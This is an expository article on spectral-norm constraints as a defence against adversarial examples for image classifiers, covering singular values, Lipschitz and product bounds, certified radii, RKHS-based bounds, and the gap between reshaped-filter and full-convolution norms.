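# Spectral-norm constraints on neural network weights as a defence against adversarial examples

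## Adversarial examples, singular values and sensitivity

The weights of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts, form a matrix in each layer. A spectral-norm constraint limits how far each matrix can stretch any vector it multiplies, so a small change in a layer's input cannot cause a very large change in its output. Researchers have used these constraints to stabilize the training of image generators and to improve results from small datasets. They have also tried them as a defence, hoping to make image classifiers harder to fool with tiny, deliberate changes to a picture.

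An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model misclassifies it. The usual illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses, is a photograph of a panda. The network labels it correctly but mislabels a second picture that a person cannot tell from the first. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, by shifting the values in an image by .007, the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. Ordinary noise of that size would hardly ever change the label. Such perturbations take little computation to find, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, but they rarely arise by chance.

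### The size of a perturbation

A network takes in an image as a list of numbers. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of colour photographs in ten classes, are 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers. A perturbation is another list of the same length, added to the first. The two usual measures of its size are ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The ℓ2 size is its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single number in the image, however many numbers change.

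*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the perturbation limits that the public leaderboard RobustBench uses, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1: 8/255 in ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the ℓ2 limit. This difference matters for spectral-norm constraints because spectral norms measure stretching in ℓ2, while 166 of the 186 defended models in Bunzel's count come from the ℓ∞ tracks.

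Goodfellow and his co-authors used a weighted sum to explain why changes too small to see can affect a network. Suppose a unit multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker moves every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every term then increases, and the sum shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average magnitude of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96m. The effect on the sum grows as images get bigger, even though the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays fixed.

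### Margins, attacks and adversarial training

A classifier computes a score for each class, called a *logit*, before it turns the scores into probabilities. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The *margin* is the logit of the correct class minus the highest of the others. If a picture of a cat gets 4.1 for "cat" and 2.6 for the runner-up, "dog", the margin is 1.5, and an attacker has to find a perturbation that closes that gap.

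*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack of a stated size. The figure means little without both details, since a weak attack makes any model look robust. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the model provably classifies correctly under every perturbation of the stated size. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the two, because an attack may miss a perturbation that causes an error and a proof may fail for an input that is safe.

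The usual way to search for adversarial examples is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test. The *PGD attack* starts at or near the original image x. At each step it computes how the network's loss (its measure of error) depends on the pixel values, and moves the image in the direction that raises the loss. If the move has left the set of allowed images, the attack returns to the nearest allowed one. For an ℓ∞ budget the step is

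xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))),

where L is the loss, θ the weights, y the correct label, α the step length and Π the return to the allowed set. With an ℓ∞ budget, Π simply trims each pixel's total change to at most ε. With an ℓ2 budget it shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε whenever it has grown longer. A single ℓ∞ step of size ε from the original image is the older *fast gradient sign method*.

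Mądry and colleagues restarted the PGD attack from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This is decent evidence that PGD is a serious test, but failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists. Brau and colleagues describe a familiar pattern in which a new defence withstands the known attacks and then fails against a stronger or better-tuned one.

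*Adversarial training* puts the attack inside the training loop. The aim is to find weights θ that minimize the average of

max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y),

that is, the loss on the worst perturbation δ of each training image. In practice the trainer runs a few PGD steps on every batch of images, then updates the weights on the perturbed images instead of the clean ones. It remains the defence to beat. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's list classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and keeps 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at the ℓ∞ size of 8/255. The price is ordinary accuracy: the CIFAR-10 models that defend against that attack fall on average 7.59 points short of undefended models with the same or a closely related architecture. Every weight update also costs several extra passes through the network to build the attack.

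Unlike adversarial training, a cap on the spectral norms of the weights requires no attacks during training, and whatever limit it sets on the network's sensitivity holds for every input, including inputs far from the training images.

### The largest singular value

How much a matrix stretches a vector depends on the vector's direction. Take the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (−1, −2), which turns an input (a, b) into (2a + b, −a − 2b). Here is what it does to four inputs of length 1:

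| Input | Output | Length of output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, −1) | 2.24 |
| (0, 1) | (1, −2) | 2.24 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | (2.12, −2.12) | 3 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 |

No input of length 1 gives a longer output than the third. For an input (a, b), the squared length of the output is (2a + b)² + (a + 2b)² = 5a² + 8ab + 5b², which equals 5 + 8ab because a² + b² = 1. The product ab is largest when a = b, where it is ½ and the squared length is 9. It is smallest when b = −a, where it is −½ and the squared length is 1. So the matrix stretches inputs along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) threefold and leaves lengths along the other diagonal unchanged.

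The numbers 3 and 1 are the *singular values* of W. Every real matrix has a *singular value decomposition*, W = UΣVᵀ, which splits its action into a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes, and another rotation or reflection. The columns of V are the input directions, here the two diagonals. The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values, and the columns of U are the corresponding output directions. For this matrix, the input direction (0.71, 0.71) comes out along (0.71, −0.71), so input and output directions can differ.

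The *spectral norm* ‖W‖ is the largest singular value, 3 in the example. Equivalently, it is the largest possible ratio of output length to input length:

‖W‖ = max over x ≠ 0 of ‖Wx‖₂ / ‖x‖₂.

The size of a matrix's individual entries is a poor guide to its spectral norm. No entry of W exceeds 2 in magnitude, yet W can triple the length of a vector, because the contributions from the entries in each row add up when both inputs move together.

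An attacker who may change the input by a length of 0.1 can therefore move the output by 0.3, by pushing both coordinates the same way. In two dimensions, a push of the same length in a random direction does nearly as well, moving the output by about 0.22 (root mean square). In a layer with thousands of inputs, the difference can be very large. If a few singular values are large and the rest small, random noise spreads over all the directions and changes the output little, while the attacker puts the whole change into the most sensitive direction.

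An early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues is consistent with this. A network with standard training on handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method. Training on images with random noise of the same maximum size, added to or subtracted from each pixel, only reduced the error to 86.2%, while training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%. A defence has to deal with the worst direction of perturbation, and the spectral norm of a single matrix measures how much the matrix stretches an input in that direction.

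### The Lipschitz constant

The same idea extends to functions that are not matrices. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function f is the smallest number L such that

‖f(u) − f(v)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖u − v‖₂

for every pair of inputs u and v. In words, the output never moves more than L times as far as the input. For a layer that computes Wx + b the added vector b cancels in the difference, and L is just the spectral norm of W. The ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative numbers by zero, has a Lipschitz constant of 1. For the S-shaped sigmoid the constant is ¼, and Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, correct earlier work that had put it at 1.

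A classifier's Lipschitz constant describes its logits, because the predicted label jumps between classes at a decision boundary and so has no Lipschitz constant. If the logits change slowly with the input and the margin between the top logit and the others is wide, a small perturbation cannot change the label. Capping the spectral norm of every layer is one way to limit how fast the logits can change, since the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants bounds that of the whole network.

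### Two kinds of projection

The PGD attack is easy to confuse with *projected stochastic gradient descent* (projected SGD), which is a training method. Both take a gradient step and then return to the nearest allowed point, but the attack changes the network's input, while projected SGD changes its weights.

A PGD attack perturbs an image while the weights stay fixed, taking steps that increase the loss and keeping the image within a small ball of radius ε around the original. Projected SGD trains the network by changing the weights to decrease the loss, with the images fixed. It keeps the spectral norm of each weight matrix at or below τ, the *constraint radius*, which the network's designer chooses. If a step leaves a matrix with a singular value above τ, the projection lowers it to at most τ.

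In *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, Bietti, Mialon and colleagues (2019) trained some of their networks with "PGD-ℓ2 + SN projection", which combines adversarial training with a spectral-norm constraint. The method took five steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) on the images to produce adversarial examples, took a gradient step on the weights, and then projected each weight matrix back onto the set allowed by the constraint. They tested the trained networks with a 40-step PGD attack.

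### Origins of the idea

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and already suspected that weight matrices with large norms were partly responsible. Around the same time, Biggio and colleagues independently showed how to evade support vector machines and neural networks with altered inputs. To look for the source of the instability, Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, can amplify a change in its input. The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers that follow.

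None of these numbers is alarming alone, but their product is roughly 793,000. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but that large ones do not prove they exist, because a bound is an upper limit that the network may never reach. They suggested adding a penalty on the bounds to the training objective, but gave no algorithm or experiment.

*Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a training algorithm designed to resist adversarial examples. After each training step, the algorithm nudges the rows of every weight matrix towards being perpendicular to one another and equal in length, which pulls all the singular values towards a common value. This is stricter than capping the singular values, which leaves the small ones unchanged.

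A month later, Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, added the squared spectral norm of each layer to the loss as a penalty. They wanted to improve accuracy on new, unaltered images. When they trained a VGG network, a standard convolutional design, on CIFAR-10 in large batches of 4,096 images, the penalty raised test accuracy from 85.8% to 88.5%. However, a penalty only discourages large norms, so training can still produce one if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

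Bietti and his co-authors replaced the penalty with a hard limit on the layers' spectral norms. Their approach came from kernel methods, which measure a function's complexity by its RKHS norm. For a suitably smoothed convolutional network, the spectral norms of the layers give an upper bound on the RKHS norm, which in turn bounds the Lipschitz constant. They enforced the limit by projecting the weights after every gradient step. Training under a fixed limit hardly reduced the loss, so they started with a loose limit and tightened it during training. The constraint did not produce robust models by itself, but it helped when combined with adversarial training. This leaves the questions of how to limit every layer's spectral norm without spoiling training, and whether limiting the singular values can make a network robust.

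## How capped layers limit the effect of a perturbation

The layers of a network act one after another, so their effects on a perturbation multiply. If one layer can at most double the length of a change in its input and the next can at most triple it, the two together can make the change at most six times as long. Multiplying the limits for all the layers gives the *product bound*, an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

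### Deriving the product bound

The network considered here has k layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies a ReLU, except that the last layer outputs the logits without a ReLU. This section compares what happens to an image x and a perturbed copy x + δ.

The first layer computes W₁x + b₁ for one and W₁(x + δ) + b₁ for the other. Subtracting cancels everything except W₁δ, which has length at most ‖W₁‖ · ‖δ‖₂. The ReLU cannot push the two results further apart, because max(0, a) and max(0, b) never differ by more than a and b do. The second layer therefore receives two vectors at most ‖W₁‖ · ‖δ‖₂ apart, and its outputs are at most ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖δ‖₂ apart. After the last layer, the logits F satisfy

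‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖Wₖ‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖δ‖₂.

This holds for every image and every perturbation, but only if the network satisfies the derivation's assumptions. The activation functions must have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid meet this condition, but GELU and Swish, two smoother alternatives to ReLU, have constants of about 1.13 and 1.1, according to Luo and colleagues. Ten layers of GELU would raise the bound by a factor of about 3.4.

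The product also has to include every operation between the pixels and the logits, even those without a weight matrix. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, contributes a factor of 1 if the windows do not overlap. If they do overlap, a change to one value can affect several outputs. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, bound the extra factor by √n when each value falls into at most n windows. Rescaling the pixels before the first layer also counts, since dividing them by a standard deviation of 0.25 makes any two images four times as far apart.

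Finally, all the lengths are Euclidean. The spectral norm measures nothing else, which becomes expensive when the attacker's budget is in ℓ∞.

Because the bound is a product, it is very sensitive to the cap. Bietti and colleagues tried constraint radii τ from 0.5 to 1.4 on VGG-11, a convolutional network with 11 layers. If every layer of such a network has a spectral norm of at most τ, the product bound is at most τ¹¹:

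| Constraint radius τ | Bound for 11 layers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| 0.8 | 0.086 |
| 1.0 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 7.4 |
| 1.4 | 40 |

Raising the cap from 0.8 to 1.4 makes the bound about 470 times looser. These figures hold if τ caps the norm of each whole layer, but Bietti and colleagues capped the norm of a matrix made from each convolution's filters, which can be smaller than the layer's norm.

### Skip connections, batch normalization and attention

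In a *residual network*, each block computes x + φ(x), where φ usually contains two or three layers. A perturbation passes through φ and also, unchanged, through the skip connection that adds x, so the block's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 plus that of φ. If φ has two layers, each capped at 0.8, its constant is at most 0.64 and the block's is at most 1.64. Eight such blocks in a row have a bound of about 52, whereas the same sixteen layers without skip connections would have a bound of about 0.028.

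Tightening the caps can therefore never bring the bound for a residual network below 1. The true constant can be lower. For example, if φ(x) = −x/2, the block computes x/2 and halves every perturbation, but its bound is 1.5. Luo and colleagues prove a general version for networks with arbitrary skip connections, where the bound is the sum, over all paths from input to output, of the product of the constants along each path. Two residual blocks whose inner layers have constants a and b have four paths, so the bound is 1 + a + b + ab.

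*Batch normalization* can undo the cap. For each channel of a layer's output, it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation σ, both measured over the current batch of images during training. It then multiplies by a learned factor γ and adds a learned offset. After training, the mean and σ are fixed, so batch normalization multiplies any change in a channel by γ/σ (ignoring a small constant added for numerical stability). If a cap halves a layer's weights, σ also halves, and the division restores the original scale. With σ = 0.1 and γ = 1, changes in a channel grow tenfold, whatever the cap on the preceding weights.

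Tsuzuku and colleagues saw signs of this in a 16-layer residual network trained to read house numbers. They tested it with Carlini and Wagner's optimization-based C&W attack, using perturbations of ℓ2 length 0.5. Robust accuracy was 21.0% with plain weight decay, 20.4% with Yoshida and Miyato's spectral-norm penalty and 17.9% with Parseval training. Their method, which included the batch-normalization layers in the bound, reached 55.1%, but clean accuracy fell from about 98.3% to 96.4%. The method also widened the margins, so batch normalization may account for only part of the difference. Bietti and colleagues avoided the issue by leaving batch normalization out of their CIFAR-10 networks.

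Standard *attention*, the central operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant. It replaces each item in a sequence, such as a word or an image patch, with a weighted average of all the items, and it computes the weights from products of the items with one another. Because this multiplies the input by itself, the output can change faster and faster as the input grows, as x² does. Capping the weight matrices does not remove this effect. Researchers have derived bounds for inputs of limited size, but those that Luo and colleagues list grow with the length of the sequence and the size of the input. Transformers also use layer normalization, which amplifies changes more as the spread of values within an item approaches zero. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

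### The certified radius

A bound on the logits' movement becomes a guarantee about the label once it is compared with the margin. Let L be any upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the logits, such as the product bound. Suppose a perturbation δ changes the correct class's logit by a and a rival's logit by b. The whole vector of logit changes has length at most L‖δ‖₂, so

a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖₂².

The gap between the two logits shrinks by b − a. Under this limit, the worst case is an equal split, in which the correct logit falls by L‖δ‖₂/√2 and the rival rises by the same amount. The gap then shrinks by √2 · L‖δ‖₂. An image with margin M therefore keeps its label under every perturbation with

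‖δ‖₂ < M / (√2 · L).

The right-hand side is the *certified radius*. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the result in this form. L is the same for every image, so computing the radius takes a single pass through the network to find the margin.

The earlier picture of a cat had a margin of 1.5 over "dog". If L = 1, the certified radius is 1.5/1.414, or about 1.06. If L = 40, as for 11 layers capped at 1.4, it is about 0.027. Certifying an image against RobustBench's ℓ2 limit of 0.5 requires a margin above 0.71 when L = 1 and above about 28 when L = 40. Lowering the cap does not necessarily increase the certified radius, because it also tends to shrink the logits and therefore the margins.

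Tsuzuku and colleagues certified their own networks with a sharper version that treats the last layer separately. The gap between the logits of classes i and j depends only on the difference between their rows of weights, wᵢ − wⱼ, so ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂ times the Lipschitz bound for all the earlier layers can replace √2 · L. The resulting bound is never looser than the general formula with the product bound, and it is much tighter when two classes have similar weights.

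Brau and colleagues give an example of why a wide margin alone does not make a classification robust. ResNet-56, an ordinary residual network, classified a CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of length about 0.07 reduced that margin to zero. By the inequality above, the network's Lipschitz constant is at least about 100. A second network, built to have a constant of at most 1, had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

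A certificate of this kind shows that a prediction is stable, and a wrong prediction can be just as stable as a right one. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the certified images that the model classifies correctly.

### How loose the product bound can be

The product bound assumes that each layer stretches the perturbation as much as it can, but there may be no perturbation that every layer stretches this much. Suppose the first layer's matrix is diag(1, 0), which keeps the first coordinate and erases the second, and the next layer's is diag(0, 1), which keeps the second and erases the first. Both have spectral norm 1, so the product bound is 1. But the second layer erases whatever the first one keeps, with or without a ReLU between them, so the output never changes and the true Lipschitz constant is 0.

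*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) points out that a ReLU network generally reaches the bound only if the most-stretched direction coming out of each layer lines up with the most sensitive direction of the next. The ReLUs in between can improve the alignment by switching off some coordinates, but for two random directions in a high-dimensional space, the best alignment they can achieve is 1/π, where 1 would be perfect. If each layer had one dominant singular value and the layers' directions were unrelated, the bound would therefore be too large by a factor of about π for every activation layer, or nearly 100 for a network with five weight matrices and so four activation layers.

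Scaman and Virmaux compared the bound with the true Lipschitz constant on small ReLU networks with two-dimensional inputs, where a grid search over the inputs estimates the constant quite accurately.

| Layers | Product bound | Constant found by grid search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 5 | 134 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 295 | 6.5 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

The true constant hardly grew between four and seven layers, while the bound rose ninefold. For AlexNet, with different weights from those Szegedy and colleagues had used, the product bound was 36 million. A method that accounts for the alignment between neighbouring layers reduced it to about 5.5 million, but the true value is unknown.

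These networks were trained without any control of their norms, and the bound can become much tighter when training takes it into account. In its simplest form, the training method of Tsuzuku and colleagues adds √2 · c · L to every logit except the correct one before computing the loss, where c is the radius the trainer wants to certify. The loss is then low only if the network has wide margins, a small L or both. They tested the method on a small convolutional network for images of 28 by 28 pixels. After ordinary training, their layer-by-layer bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. After the modified training, it was 1.42 times the steepest slope found, and the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. Both ratios may overstate how loose the bound is, because a search can miss the steepest point.

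A plausible explanation for this improvement also applies to hard caps. The argument about misaligned directions depends on each layer having one dominant singular value. A cap flattens the top of the spectrum, so a layer may stretch many directions by the full factor τ. This makes it more likely that the next layer also stretches one of them fully.

### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

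Computing the true Lipschitz constant would avoid the looseness, but no efficient method exists for networks in general. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and a single output that adds up the hidden units, each unit is either on, passing its value along, or off, giving zero, depending on the input. The slope of the network at a given input is the sum of the weight rows of the units that are on, and the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest such sum any input can produce. With 100 hidden units, there may be 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off units, or about 10³⁰.

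Assuming that P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can compute the Lipschitz constant of every network of the kind just described, even by skipping most of the combinations. Scaman and Virmaux proved this by showing how to write any instance of an NP-hard problem, maximizing a convex quadratic function over a cube, as such a network. An efficient way to compute Lipschitz constants would therefore solve the quadratic problem efficiently, along with every other problem in NP. Luo and colleagues note that even approximating the constant is intractable under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

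Computing a network's Lipschitz constant is hard in the worst case, but good estimates are possible for particular networks. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) formulates the estimation as a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem. On networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, its bounds almost equalled the true constant. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) describes an exact method for small networks, with lengths measured in ℓ1 or ℓ∞, and applies it to networks of increasing width trained on the same data. The true constant grew only slightly with width, while the absolute error of the faster estimates kept increasing.

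Such methods are useful for examining a finished network. For training, the product bound has the advantage of splitting into a separate condition on each layer, which an algorithm can enforce after every step. Its looseness never makes a certificate wrong, but the certified radius may be far smaller than the true one. The looseness can also make the caps stricter than necessary, because forcing the bound down to 1 may force the true constant well below 1 and leave the network less able to separate the classes.

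### The cost of an ℓ∞ budget

Converting between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ loosens the guarantee further. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows perturbations of ℓ2 length up to about 1.74, so an ℓ2 certificate covers the whole budget only if its radius exceeds 1.74. This requires a margin above √2 × 1.74 × L, or about 2.46L, compared with 0.71L for the ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The cat picture, with a margin of 1.5 and L = 1, has a radius of 1.06, which guarantees safety only up to about 4.9/255 in ℓ∞.

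Much of this extra margin protects against changes outside the attacker's budget. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a perturbation of ℓ2 length √3, or about 1.73. An ℓ2 certificate that covers invisible changes of 8/255 across the whole image must also cover this highly visible change to one pixel. The ℓ2 radius needed grows with the size of the image. For a colour image 224 pixels square, an ℓ∞ budget of only 4/255 allows perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 6.1.

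Tsuzuku and colleagues ran into the same problem. Their median radius of 1.02 translates to 0.036 in ℓ∞, whereas Kolter and Wong, using the same network and a much slower method designed for ℓ∞, had certified more than 94% of images at 0.1. Brau and colleagues give the radius of a certificate derived directly in ℓ∞ as M/(2L), where L must bound the network's sensitivity in ℓ∞. For a weight matrix, this sensitivity is the largest sum of absolute values in any row, which a cap on the spectral norm does not control directly.

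### The RKHS norm

Bietti and colleagues derived their constraint from kernel methods. These methods map each input x to a point Φ(x) in another space, often one with infinitely many dimensions, and predict with a linear function in that space, f(x) = ⟨f, Φ(x)⟩. Functions of this form make up a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, or RKHS. The *RKHS norm* of f, written R here, is the length of f as a vector in that space. A function with a small norm varies slowly and is simple in the sense the kernel defines.

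For a network with a single output f(x), whose sign decides between two classes, |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ R · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖, because the change in an inner product is at most the product of the two lengths involved. The kernel that Bietti and Mairal constructed for convolutional networks never moves two points further apart, so ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖₂. Therefore |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ R · ‖x − x′‖₂, and R is at least as large as the Lipschitz constant. With suitable pooling layers, the norm also limits how much the output changes when the image shifts or deforms slightly, which the product bound does not address separately from other changes.

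Nobody can compute R for a realistic network, but it lies between quantities that training can control:

steepest slope of f ≤ R ≤ ω(‖W₁‖, …, ‖Wₖ‖),

where ω is a function that increases with each of the spectral norms. Capping every norm at τ therefore caps R as well.

R is the largest value of ⟨f, u⟩ over all vectors u of length at most 1, so searching only some of these vectors gives a lower bound on R. Restricting u to the differences Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x), with δ of length at most 1, gives the largest increase in output that such a perturbation can cause. Adding this quantity to the training loss gives an *adversarial penalty*. A *gradient penalty* uses the steepest slope instead. Both resemble adversarial training, but they are separate from the classification loss and do not need labelled images. In practice, Bietti and colleagues search only around the images in each training batch, so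 the network may still have steep regions elsewhere.

Their measurements suggest that this happens with adversarial training. As they increased its strength on CIFAR-10, the largest output change they could find near the training images fell, while the product of the spectral norms rose. They infer that such networks may be stable only near the training data, although this is enough to make many test images robust. The product can be a loose bound, however, so it might have risen because the bound became looser, not because the function became steeper. The two measures stayed closer together with adversarial and gradient penalties. Their mismatch under adversarial training is one argument for combining it with a spectral-norm constraint.

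### A bound on adversarial error

The RKHS norm also leads to a statement about images the network has never seen. Consider two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, with y · f(x) as the margin. Let err(f, ε) be the probability that an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can cause an error on a new example, and let T(m) be the share of the n training examples with a margin below m. Bietti and colleagues prove that, with high probability over the choice of training examples, every function f in the RKHS and every γ > 0 satisfy

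err(f, ε) ≤ T(γ + 2εR) + Õ(R · B / (γ√n)).

Here B is the root-mean-square length of the points Φ(x) for the training images, and Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The first term is the share of training examples whose margins are too narrow to withstand the attack with γ to spare. The second allows for the difference between the training set and new data, and it shrinks as the training set grows. A smaller R reduces both terms, provided the margins do not shrink along with it.

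Suppose R = 2, ε = 0.25 and γ = 0.5. The threshold is then 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 × 2 = 1.5, so if 8% of training examples have margins below 1.5, the bound is 8% plus the second term. A perturbation of length ε can reduce a margin by at most εR, which is half the 2εR added to γ in the threshold. The extra factor of 2 arises because the proof covers functions of every possible norm at once by rounding R up to the next power of two, which can nearly double R.

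This result cannot be used directly as a certificate because R is again unknown. Replacing R with an upper bound keeps the statement valid but may make it too weak to be informative. Bietti and colleagues instead divided their trained networks' margins by the adversarial lower bound before plotting them. The plots are useful for comparing networks, but they do not provide a guarantee about the error rate because the lower bound may be well below R.

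The networks they trained also differ from those in the theory. The RKHS contains convolutional networks without biases and with a smooth approximation of the ReLU, while a standard VGG network has biases and ordinary ReLUs. Bietti and colleagues say they hope methods derived for the smooth version will work on the original. The product bound applies to standard networks anyway, because biases cancel and ordinary ReLUs are 1-Lipschitz. Limiting the spectral norm of every layer therefore limits the effect of a perturbation even without the kernel theory, but the bound on adversarial error has been proved only for the smoothed networks.

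## Reshaped filters and the full convolution

The product bound multiplies the spectral norms of whole layers. For a fully connected layer, the spectral norm is that of the weight matrix. A convolutional layer, however, applies a few small filters at every position in the image, so its weight matrix is much smaller than the matrix of the whole operation. If the filters are k × k pixels, the norm of the whole operation can be up to k times that of the weight matrix.

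### From filters to a matrix

A convolutional layer turns an image with c channels, such as red, green and blue, into one with d channels. To compute one output channel at one position, it takes the k×k patch of the input around that position, multiplies each of the patch's ck² numbers by a weight and adds up the products. Each output channel has its own set of weights, called a filter. Writing each filter as a row gives the *reshaped filter matrix* R, which has d rows and ck² columns. If p is the patch written as a list in the same order, the output at that position is Rp. Some software computes convolutions this way, copying out the patches and multiplying them by R, as *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2022) describes.

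The matrix of the full convolution, A, takes the entire image as one long list and returns the entire output. Its spectral norm is the *convolution operator norm*, the number used in the product bound. A can be very large. Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Fantastic Four*, give the example of a layer with 64 filters of 7×7 pixels, applied to a colour image 224 pixels square, where A has 802,816 rows and 150,528 columns, while R has 64 rows and 147 columns.

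Bietti and colleagues bound the RKHS norm using the norm of each layer's full linear operator, but their algorithm computes the singular values of R and clips those above τ. They give simplicity as their only reason and mention clipping the full convolution as an alternative. Clipping R also has the advantage that the result keeps R's shape, so it converts directly back into k×k filters.

### How far the two norms can differ

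Suppose the filters move one pixel at a time (a *stride* of 1) and the image is at least k pixels wide and high. Then

‖R‖ ≤ ‖A‖ ≤ k‖R‖.

For the lower bound, let v be a patch of length 1 that R stretches most, so that Rv has length ‖R‖. An image that contains v and is zero everywhere else also has length 1. The output at the position whose input is exactly this patch has length ‖R‖, and the outputs at other positions can only add to the total. A therefore stretches this image by a factor of at least ‖R‖.

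For the upper bound, let x be any image. The squared length of the output Ax is the sum of its squared lengths at all positions, and each of these is at most ‖R‖² times the squared length of the patch there. Each pixel appears in at most k² patches, so the patches' squared lengths sum to at most k²‖x‖². Hence ‖Ax‖² ≤ k²‖R‖²‖x‖², so ‖Ax‖ ≤ k‖R‖‖x‖.

The proof covers both common ways of handling the edges of an image. *Zero padding* surrounds the image with zeros, and *circular padding* wraps it round, so a filter that reaches past the right edge continues from the left.

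There are filters at both ends of the range. If a 3×3 filter has a single non-zero weight w, in the centre, R is a row with one non-zero entry and ‖R‖ = |w|. The convolution multiplies the whole image by w, so its operator norm is also |w| and the ratio of the operator norm to ‖R‖ is 1. A 3×3 averaging filter has nine weights of 1/9, so ‖R‖ = √(9 × 1/81) = 1/3. With circular padding, averaging leaves a constant image unchanged, so the operator norm is at least 1. The upper bound is 3 × 1/3 = 1, so the operator norm is 1 and the ratio is 3.

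The difference compounds with depth. In a network of eight layers, each with one input channel, one output channel and a 3×3 filter whose weights are all 1/3, every layer has ‖R‖ = √(9 × 1/9) = 1 and so satisfies a cap of τ = 1. But on a constant image with circular padding, each layer's output is the sum of nine equal values divided by 3, which is three times its input. Eight layers therefore amplify the image by a factor of 3⁸ = 6,561, and ReLUs between the layers change nothing if the image is positive. Brightening every pixel by 1/255, too little to notice, would raise every output value by about 26. With zero padding, the largest amplification for a 32×32 image is still about 6,250.

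### What τ guarantees

Capping ‖R‖ at τ guarantees only that the spectral norm of a 3×3 convolution is at most 3τ. A standard VGG-11 has eight 3×3 convolutions and three fully connected layers, so its product bound is 3⁸ × τ¹¹. At τ = 0.8 this is about 560, whereas capping the norm of each whole layer at τ would give 0.086. At τ = 0.5, the smallest radius Bietti and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, the bound is still 3.2.

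Ordinary trained filters are not far from these worst cases. Singla and Feizi list norms for ResNet-18, a residual network trained on ImageNet. In its sixteen 3×3 layers, the operator norm (computed for circular padding and stride 1) is between 1.6 and 2.7 times ‖R‖, and typically about 2.3 times. Across eight layers with that ratio, the product of the operator norms would be roughly 700 times the product of the reshaped norms. This network was trained without a cap, so the ratios may differ in a constrained one. Still, a cap on ‖R‖ does not discourage smooth filters like the averaging filter, for which the ratio is largest.

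Bietti and colleagues found that the constraint alone did not produce robust networks. However, they capped ‖R‖, and because of the gap, the operator norms may have stayed well above τ. Their result is therefore weaker evidence against capping the operator norms.

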